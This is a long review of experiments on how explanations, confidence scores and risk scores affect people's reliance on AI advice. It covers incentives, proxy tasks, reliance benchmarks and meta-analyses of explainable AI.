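Zhang and colleagues point out that the hotel review experiment was a weak test of explanations, because the classifier was so much more accurate than the participants that they did better simply by following it more often.

The comparison is stricter when the person and the model are equally accurate, because the model alone is then right as often as the person alone. Someone who switches to the model's answer in a random share of disagreements will gain as much accuracy as they lose, so an explanation that merely persuades people to switch does not make them more accurate.

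Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a weakness shared by earlier studies that had credited explanations with improving decisions. In each study, people with a model's help did better than people alone but worse than the model alone. In the income task, for example, accuracy was 73% for people with help, 65% for people alone and 75% for the model. The researchers therefore looked for complementary performance, in which people with a model's help do better than either alone, on tasks where people and the model had similar accuracy.

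Their participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, and about 100 in each condition passed the screening and finished the task. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer with its confidence score, either without an explanation or with one of several kinds:

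- **The predicted answer only.** Highlights marked the words that most supported the AI's answer to a review question. For the LSAT, participants read a short argument in its favour.
- **The two likeliest answers.** Participants saw reasons for both.
- **Adaptive.** Participants saw reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low, and otherwise only for the predicted one.

LIME produced most of the highlights. One of the researchers selected better ones by hand and wrote the LSAT arguments with the help of a preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so the researcher wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong ones.

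| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy in a pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Relative gain over people alone from seeing the AI's answer and confidence | About 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Further change in accuracy from explaining the predicted answer | Not significant (p = 0.24) | Not significant (p = 0.22) | Not significant (p = 0.64) |
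| Effect of that explanation when the AI was wrong | Lower accuracy | 5% higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |

Every group that had the AI's help achieved complementary performance in all three tasks. In the main experiment, people judged 82% of beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the answer. The spread of individual scores implies a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points on the difference between the last two figures, so the explanations are unlikely to have added more than about one point.

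For beer reviews and LSAT questions, showing people reasons for the AI's predicted answer made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants learned to rely on the AI less. Of this group, 30% reported mostly ignoring it, compared with 11% in the LSAT task.

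The confidence scores gave people enough information to outperform the AI. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who copied its answers on the high-confidence reviews and was right on 82% of the others would score 89% overall, the same as the average among people who saw the scores.

This doesn't prove that people used such a strategy. Only 22% of those who described their approach mentioned the confidence score. No condition showed the AI's answer without a score, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the score and how much from having a second opinion. The researchers also kept only reviews with an unambiguous right answer, so a careful reader should have been able to catch the AI's eight mistakes.

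Adaptive explanations came closest to working as intended. They made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers in any task. Doubting the AI helps only if people can then find the right answer themselves, and people also had to catch the few mistakes the AI made with high confidence. Participants still liked the hand-made adaptive explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only the answer and its confidence score.

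### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Courts and banks already use models that output the probability of a bad outcome, which resembles a confidence score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 crowdworkers to estimate how likely defendants were to commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 people from a set of 500 real defendants, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A randomly chosen group also saw a model's risk score.

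The researchers knew what each defendant had done after release, so they could score every estimate:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 50% scores 0.75 either way, while an estimate of 0% scores 1 for a defendant who complied and 0 for one who did not.

People who saw the risk score made less accurate estimates than the model. Their opinions of the model's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to its actual accuracy and fairness, and the more confident they were in their own performance, the worse they tended to perform. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.48 between confidence and accuracy within individuals, because a person may know which of their answers are less likely to be right without knowing how accurate they are overall.

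To see how strongly the risk score affected estimates for each defendant, the researchers used a measure similar to weight of advice, but compared two groups of people instead of one person's first and second estimates:

influence = (w − u) / (r − u)

Here r is the model's risk score for a defendant, u is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, and w is the average estimate of people who did. If the average estimate of a defendant's risk is 30% without the score and 40% with it, and the model's score is 50%, the influence is 0.5. The researchers left out 112 defendants for whom r and u were almost equal.

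When the risk score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised their estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the model's score for Black defendants. The model did not use race, but the participants could see it, as a judge would. Leaving race out of a model therefore does not guarantee that people will use its scores the same way for Black and white defendants. The defendants were real and the researchers did not vary their race, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

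Green and Chen then tested whether a different presentation would help, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Participants estimated risks for defendants or for people applying for loans. Some saw only the score, while others also saw how each attribute had raised or lowered it. In another version, participants made their own estimate before seeing the score and could then update it. In another, they learned the true outcome after each case. The researchers set three standards for a good presentation: people should be more accurate with the model than without it, they should be able to judge its accuracy and their own and rely on it accordingly, and they should use it in the same way for people of different races.

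Almost every presentation improved accuracy, but none met the other two standards. Bansal and colleagues scale one result from the loan task so that 0 is the accuracy of people alone and 1 is the accuracy of the model. People with the model's help scored 0.682, about two-thirds of the improvement they would have gotten by copying the model's predictions. Bansal and colleagues describe the versions with updating and feedback as effective, though still short of complementary performance. All of these participants were lay people, and judges or loan officers may use scores differently.

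### Faithful explanations and random ones

An explanation can sound convincing and still misrepresent the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of explanations that people easily confuse. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, a plausible one makes sense to people, and a useful one helps them achieve their goals.

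Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, directly varied the faithfulness of explanations. Their 286 participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. The researchers made the 3% classifier by training a copy of the 97% one with all the labels reversed. Participants saw either no highlights or four highlighted words in each tweet, chosen faithfully or at random.

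To check the highlights, the researchers ran each classifier on only the four highlighted words. Its prediction matched the original at least 97% of the time with the faithful words and about three-quarters of the time with the random ones.

The table shows participants' average trust ratings and how often they changed a right label to a wrong one to match the classifier, as a share of the chances they had to do so.

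| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Reported trust | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected reported trust more than highlights did. Highlights never raised trust, and random highlights significantly lowered it for the classifier that was 76% accurate. People who used the best classifier reported the most trust when they saw no highlights, but they accepted its mistakes most often when they saw faithful highlights.

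If this pattern is real, faithful explanations can increase over-reliance. But the best classifier made at most one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, and each condition had only about 32 people, so the 36% represents a dozen people at most. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and highly variable. The classifier that was 76% accurate gave people more mistakes to catch, and the type of highlight made almost no difference to how often people accepted its mistakes.

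### Advice based on photographs and specifications

Current AI systems often combine several kinds of information, such as images and text, but users normally see only the final answer. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether people make better decisions when they can see what each kind of information suggests. Its 240 participants each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, had assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the technical specifications and once from both. The assessment based on both served as the advice and was right for 75% of the cars.

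All participants saw this advice. Some also saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, and some saw a written explanation for each assessment.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
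| All of these | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People followed 77.4% of the correct advice with the richest display, up from 67.8% with the plainest, but they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Their accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points, nearly all of it because they followed the advice more often. They agreed with the advice 9.2 points more often overall, which with a 75% accurate model would raise their accuracy by about 4.6 points even if they could not tell right advice from wrong.

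The evidence is stronger for the increase in following right advice than for the decrease in overriding wrong advice. The four conditions differed significantly in how often participants followed right advice (p < 0.001), but not in how often they overrode wrong advice (p = 0.22). When the researchers combined the conditions with and without explanations, showing the separate assessments did significantly reduce overrides of wrong advice (p = 0.04).

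When the separate assessments agreed with each other, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing the assessments had almost no effect when they conflicted.

Agreement was a useless cue in this experiment because the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants could not have known this and received no feedback that might have revealed it. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources is often a good reason to believe them, but it is a weaker reason when both assessments come from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice.

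### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

Most of these explanations describe the model. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also gave people material about the question itself. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and it was right on half of them. Participants decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. They had five minutes for each claim and could click to open two documents that the model had used.

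The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, all of which saw a figure for the model's certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third read only a restatement of the verdict.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
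| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

Across all three groups, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This gap of almost 38 percentage points is about three times the gap in the used-car experiment. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.16), and their effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong verdicts.

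About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and participants reported basing 68% of their decisions on the documents, more than on any other source. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations therefore seem to have replaced some of this reading, apparently without making people much better or worse at spotting wrong verdicts.

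The certainty figure misled people much as agreement between the assessments did in the used-car experiment. People used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds of verdict were right equally often.

The experiment does not show that the documents helped, because no group went without them. It also used only eight claims, and people who chose to do more research never had to give their own answer. But participants told right verdicts from wrong ones much better than people in most of the earlier experiments.

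### Answers that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a general account of such results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is right. Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person must trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

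A route through a maze is like the solution to a class of problems in computer science, hard to find but quick to check. A route drawn by the AI can help even a person who is better at mazes, because the AI may find a route that the person missed. A valid route shows that the maze can be solved. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still exist.

By contrast, highlighted words and lists of important attributes describe how the model reached its answer. Learning that a defendant's previous arrests raised the risk score does not let a person check whether this defendant will return to court. For the same reason, Fok and Weld think an explanation's faithfulness to the model has little bearing on the accuracy of a decision, though they accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults.

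Their paper lists 29 experimental tasks from published studies. They judge that the explanations let people check the answer in five of the tasks, and they count all five as achieving complementary performance. In the 24 tasks where the explanations did not allow this, people and models achieved complementary performance in only three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, and in all three they also did so without explanations.

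The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were checkable. Two of the tasks involved multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written reasons for the answers. They class the reasons as checkable in the task that succeeded, where people could interact with the system, and as uncheckable in the one that failed. One of the five successes, a trivia game, is also in doubt, because Bansal and colleagues, who included both Fok and Weld, concluded that the AI would have done better alone.

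The income, risk-score and used-car experiments fit the argument well. In each, explanations gave people little or no new information for checking the predictions, and people did not get measurably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The tweet experiment somewhat supports the claim about faithfulness, since faithful highlights did not help people reject the classifier's mistakes.

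The review and LSAT tasks show that the argument needs refining. To be useful, an explanation must make checking an answer much easier than solving the problem from scratch. Anyone can check whether a beer review is positive by reading it, which took people about 17 seconds. Highlights could hardly make this faster without encouraging people to skip the part that contradicts the AI. An argument for an LSAT answer can be checked in principle, but a reader who can find the flaw in a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may be able to solve the question without help. Only 2% of LSAT participants reported using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

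Complementary performance also does not require an explanation that people can check. Bansal and colleagues' participants achieved it with an answer and a confidence score, which gave them no way to check the answer. They only needed to be right often enough when the AI was likely to be wrong. People in the income task were not right often enough in such cases, so confidence scores changed whose answer they chose without making them more accurate.

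The fact-checking results best support Fok and Weld's argument, because people who could consult the evidence rejected most of the wrong verdicts, and adding a written explanation of the model's reasoning had no measurable effect. To test the argument directly, researchers could show everyone the same claims and verdicts and randomly assign who can consult the evidence.

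## What payment, task choice and missing benchmarks do to the results

Random assignment makes it fair to compare two groups of participants, but it doesn't correct for conditions that all of them share. These include how much the researchers pay, what they ask people to do, what standard they judge the answers by, and whom they recruit.

### Flat fees and bonuses

The apartment study paid everyone $2.50 regardless of how accurate their estimates were, so someone who cared only about money would have clicked through the apartments as fast as possible.

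Careless answers make groups look more alike. If a tenth of the people in every group answer at random, a true difference of ten percentage points shrinks to nine. Flat pay is therefore a bigger problem for the apartment study's failure to find a difference in reliance than for the differences it did find. People with a model priced apartments much better than people without one, so many participants clearly made an effort. But flat pay may help explain why participants who could see the two-feature formula were still off by $132,000 when they guessed its predictions.

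Yin and colleagues included bonuses in their first speed-dating experiment to guard against this kind of criticism. Everyone earned $1.50, and a randomly chosen group also earned ten cents per correct final answer, up to $4. Before the halfway screen, the bonus had no significant effect on agreement with the model (p = 0.30), switching (p = 0.11) or reported trust (p = 0.92), and it had no significant effect after the screen either. Yin and colleagues caution that higher stakes might matter, for example when doctors make life-or-death decisions.

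A large maximum bonus may still give people little reason to think harder about the model if using its advice well adds little to their earnings. Someone who improved from 60% to 80% correct over 40 dates would have earned an extra 80 cents. In the hotel review study, which paid two cents per correct answer, copying all 20 labels would have earned about 14 cents more than judging the reviews without help. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that we should expect bonuses to have little effect when the information on the screen adds so little to what people can earn.

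*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews how researchers paid crowdworkers in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions, the latest from 2023. Of these, 83 mention a base payment, 52 mention a bonus and 47 mention both. Eight do not mention pay. Most bonuses depended on performance. For example, some researchers paid a fixed sum to everyone above a certain accuracy, while others picked one prediction at random and paid if it was right.

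Researchers rarely explained how they decided what to pay participants, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few teams that deliberately varied pay used different tasks and reached different conclusions. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while Yin and colleagues found no effect on trust.

### Paying people to admit that they don't know

In the speed-dating task, people who wanted the bonus had good reason to follow the model, because it was usually more accurate than they were. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, instead used questions on which following the AI was a mistake. In five online experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline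 to answer.

Some participants had access to answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that online texts seldom mention. In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without the AI refused to answer 36% and 44% of the time, compared with 6% and 3% for people with it.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, while in the earlier studies people had to ask for it.

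| Study | Stakes | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 3, people asked for the AI's answer on average on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.3 when it was not. In all three studies, people with access to the AI gave more right answers when money was at stake. In Studies 3 and 4, which reminded people of the stakes at every question, those with access also declined more often.

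But access to the AI reduced refusals by about as much with stakes as without them. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would increase refusals less when people had the AI, but none of the three studies supported this. Judging by the averages for Study 3, people with stakes lost about half a cent per question without the AI and six cents with it.

These results suggest that people accept bad advice more often when they are paid a flat fee, but still accept it when money is at stake. In Study 3, the share of questions answered correctly was 17 percentage points higher without the AI than with it when nothing was at stake, and 11 points higher when money was. However, a participant who expected the AI to be as reliable as usual had good reason to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually right, or stakes above ten cents.

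### Predicting the AI's answer instead of making a decision

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict a model's output or to rate the explanations, which is easier than setting up a realistic decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these proxy tasks give the same results as realistic decisions. They ran two experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was correct on 75% of them. The question was always whether fat made up more than a certain share of the meal's nutrients.

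In the proxy experiment, 183 crowdworkers saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 crowdworkers made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation and 18 had no AI. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind in the first half of the session and the other kind in the second.

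| Task | Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI's answer | Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI's answer | Right predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Making the decision | Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Making the decision | Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Making the decision | Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
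| Making the decision | Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Those who made decisions preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more, although they did better with similar meals when the AI was wrong (p = 0.01). A researcher who used only the proxy task would have found no difference in performance, and one who relied on the ratings in the decision task would have chosen the explanation that led to more over-reliance.

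Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort, since people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when they make their own decision. In the proxy experiment, participants found the lists of ingredients more demanding. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

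The researchers recruited participants separately for the two experiments, so the comparison between the tasks is not randomised. They also paid participants $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the decision task. But they repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

They also found that people with explanations made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations (p = 0.02), but this finding is less secure. The recommendation-only group had 19 members, and the published statistics imply that the test treated each person's 24 answers as though they came from 24 different people, which overstates how certain the result is.

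The apartment study supports the warning about proxy tasks, since the people who were best at guessing the model's predictions did not follow it more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured both how well people guessed the predictions and how closely they followed them, so they were not misled. But guessing the model's predictions is the right task for some purposes. A developer looking for faults in a model needs to know what it will do.

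### How much of the possible gain people captured

Lai and Tan report that seeing the predicted label improved people's accuracy on hotel reviews by about 21% in relative terms, and that the label with a statement of the model's accuracy improved it by about 46%. Both figures take the 51.1% accuracy of people without help as the starting point. They don't show how much further people could have improved. Anyone who copied every label would have been right 87% of the time, so a more informative measure is the share of the available gain:

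share of gain = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (model's accuracy − accuracy alone)

For the label alone, the share is (61.9 − 51.1) / (87 − 51.1) = 10.8 / 35.9, or 30%. The other shares can also be calculated from the published averages.

| Help | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|
| Graded highlights without a label | 18% |
| Label | 30% |
| Label and random highlights | 51% |
| Label and similar reviews | 52% |
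| Label and graded highlights | 60% |
| Label and stated accuracy | 65% |

Even with the best display, people captured only about two-thirds of the improvement they could have had by copying the model. By the same measure, people captured about 57% of the possible reduction in error in the first apartment experiment and 80% of the possible gain in accuracy in the income task. The income figure is high partly because the model was only ten percentage points more accurate than people alone, so 80% of the gain was eight points.

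This measure stops being useful when people and the model are about equally good. In the beer review task, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% with the AI's help, while the AI was right 84% of the time, so the formula gives a share of 350%. Copying the AI is a poor standard then, because a person who combines its answers with their own can do much better.

### Following too rarely and following in the wrong cases

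Guo and colleagues use a stricter standard. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's answer, and who knows how often each is right in cases of that kind. The ideal decision-maker must choose one of the two answers. The framework compares people with three results:

- **The rational baseline** is the better of two fixed policies, always using the person's own answer or always using the model's.
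- **The rational benchmark** is the result of choosing whichever answer is more likely to be right in each case.
- **The mis-reliant benchmark** is the best result the ideal decision-maker could get by following the model in only as many disagreements as the person did.

In the invented example of a person judging 100 reviews, the person and the model disagreed on 40. The model was right on 30 of these, and the person switched to its answer on 15. Suppose the ideal decision-maker can use the wording of the reviews to sort the 40 into two groups. The model is right on 28 of the 30 reviews in one group and on 2 of the 10 in the other.

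| Strategy | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 60 |
| Always follow the model (rational baseline) | 80 |
| Follow the model only in the group of 30 (rational benchmark) | 86 |
| Follow the model on 15 of those 30 (mis-reliant benchmark) | 73 |
| What the person did | 69 |

The person got 17 fewer answers right than the benchmark. They lost 13 of these by switching on 15 reviews instead of 30, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lost the other four by switching on the wrong reviews, which is discrimination loss. To compare experiments, the researchers divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is six here.

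When Guo and colleagues applied this method to the hotel reviews, the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's own answers, so the researchers consider the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

They also found that graded highlights and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance loss, but the accuracy statement led to less discrimination loss. They suggest that knowing the model's accuracy helped people tell when to follow it. The 87% figure was the same for every review, so it is not obvious how it could have helped.

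The result was different for the LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If this is right, changing how much people trust the AI in general would not help much, and they would need better information about which answers to doubt.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Riccardo Fogliato and others asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who gave their own answer first and people who saw the AI's recommendation immediately. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore improve how often people follow advice without helping them choose when to follow it.

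The ideal decision-maker's result is hard to estimate because every review is a different text, so the researchers cannot directly measure how often the model is right about reviews just like it. Their main method assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, which sets the benchmark too high. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. The hotel-review result is especially secure, because even a benchmark that was too high was barely better than copying the model.

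Researchers can also combine human and machine judgements without showing people any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests this approach on data that include the 1,600 judgements by Lai and Tan's unaided participants. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues suggests that these reviews leave little room to improve on the model.

### Whether participants could have known the best answer

Like Guo and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues want researchers to judge a decision by the information the person had, not by its outcome. They conclude that an experiment can show people decided badly only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision. Participants must therefore know how the researchers will score each answer and have enough information to judge how likely each outcome is.

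"Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions" examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Fourteen paid everyone a flat fee, so the rule researchers used to score answers had no effect on what participants earned.

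The table shows how they classified some of the experiments on crowdworkers.

| Experiment | Enough information to find the best answer | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | In some conditions | Yes |
| Speed dating and stated accuracy | No | In most conditions |
| Fake hotel reviews (2019) | In some conditions | No |
| Risk scores for defendants (Green and Chen) | Yes | No |
| Beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions | Yes | No |
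| Fat content of meals | No | Yes |

This criticism affects how to read the share-of-gain figures. In the main hotel review experiment, five groups saw the model's predicted labels, but only one was told that the model was 87% accurate. People who saw the label alone had no good way to know they should copy it. They captured 30% of the available gain at least partly because they lacked this information, not necessarily because they used the label badly.

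Hullman and colleagues also object to experiments that state one accuracy and show participants another, because it is unclear what participants should believe. Yin and colleagues did this deliberately to learn how each figure affects trust. The findings about what their participants did still hold, but it is harder to say whether they trusted the model too much or too little.

One possible reply is that real users of a model often lack this information too. Hullman and colleagues answer that people outside the laboratory have their own goals and background knowledge, which an experiment does not reproduce by leaving its instructions vague. They accept that researchers can describe what people do in such a situation, but not that researchers can call this behaviour biased. They also accept that a randomised experiment can show that one display leads to more accurate answers than another,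 even if participants did not know how their answers would be scored. The criticism therefore does not invalidate the comparison between transparent and black-box models.

Hullman later argued in a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, that the field has never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. Unless an explanation's purpose is stated, researchers cannot say what its best use would be.

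### Lay people and experts

Crowdworkers are a reasonable sample of the people who might use a model to price a home or choose whom to date. Judges and doctors differ from them in training and in what they risk by being wrong, and they may have information about a case that the model lacks. This could help them catch more of the model's mistakes, or make them too quick to dismiss good predictions.

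When Logg and colleagues compared professional forecasters with lay people, the forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight, so experience doesn't always make people more willing to use good advice. But participants saw only a number, so the comparison doesn't show how experts would respond to a transparent model or highlighted words.

AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes tests of explanations with specialists. In one, fraud analysts used three explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter. AIhub reports that none of them improved the analysts' decisions compared with the baseline. This matches many of the results with crowdworkers, although no lay group did the same task.

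The fraud study also shows why researchers often recruit lay people. The analysts had to take time from their daily work to participate, which caused many practical problems. For their next project, on matching scientific papers with reviewers, the researchers began with a proxy task and substitute users.

### How careful crowdworkers are

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited only workers with high approval ratings. They cite several studies in which such workers were about as attentive, honest and hard-working as members of commercial survey panels and university participants.

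Some workers still fail very easy checks. In the two experiments on the fat content of meals, Buçinca and colleagues asked common-sense questions such as "What color is the sky?" Because of their answers, they excluded 17 of 200 people (8.5%) from the proxy experiment and 11 of 113 (9.7%) from the other. Such questions catch only the most careless participants. Excluding people can also bias a comparison if one version of the experiment causes more people to fail the checks.

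Repeat entries also occurred on Prolific, the recruitment site Marcoccia and colleagues used. In Study 2, 19 of the 831 responses were repeats under the same participant ID, as were 19 of the 862 in Study 3. The researchers kept only each person's first entry. They did not record whether participants who overrode the AI had looked up answers online or asked another AI system. People in the groups without AI access could have done the same, which would have made the measured effect of access smaller than the true one.

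## What many such experiments show when pooled

Each of these experiments used its own task, screens and participants, so any single result may depend on those choices. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect and how much it varies. On average, people with AI advice do better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever is better. Explaining the advice adds little to their performance.

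### Putting different tasks on one scale

Researchers cannot directly average percentages of correct answers with dollar errors in apartment prices. They first convert each result to a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average with help − average without help) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose people judge 70% of reviews correctly with advice and 64% without it, and the standard deviation is 12 percentage points. Dividing the 6-point difference by 12 gives a standardised difference of 0.5. In a pricing task, people might be off by $200,000 with advice and $240,000 without it, with a standard deviation of $80,000. The standardised difference is again 0.5, with the sign reversed because smaller errors are better.

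By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average person with advice does better than 69% of people without it. Most of the figures below are Hedges' g, a version that corrects for small experiments' tendency to overestimate the difference.

This scale makes the same improvement look smaller on a short test than on a long one, because luck spreads scores more widely on a short test. If everyone had a 64% chance of judging each review correctly, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10.7 percentage points over 20 reviews and 5.4 over 80. A gain of six points would then be about 0.6 standard deviations on the short test and 1.1 on the long one.

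An average can also hide large differences between experiments. Effects of 0.9, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.5 average 0.2, although none of the four experiments found a small benefit. Meta-analyses therefore often report a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which shows only how precisely researchers know the average.

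### Explained advice and plain advice

For *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues searched for experiments that measured people's performance with and without explanations. They found 393 articles and kept nine. To qualify, an experiment had to use a classification task, report average accuracy and its spread, and put different people in each condition. The first rule excludes the apartment study, whose participants estimated prices. The nine articles include the 2020 hotel review tutorials, the income task and Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

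Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, repeated the exercise with 27 articles, also on classification tasks. The table shows both sets of estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice compared with no advice | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Participants in that comparison | 5,083 | 4,589 |
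| Explained advice compared with plain advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Participants in that comparison | 999 | 7,706 |

The first comparison cannot show that explanations help, because people with explained advice also saw the AI's answer. The second isolates the explanation's effect. Haag's larger sample makes the small benefit statistically significant, but if people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would raise accuracy by less than one point.

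Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding many participants after the experiment. Explanations had an average effect of 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Haag also found no significant difference among explanations that show which features mattered, similar cases, or what would have changed the prediction.

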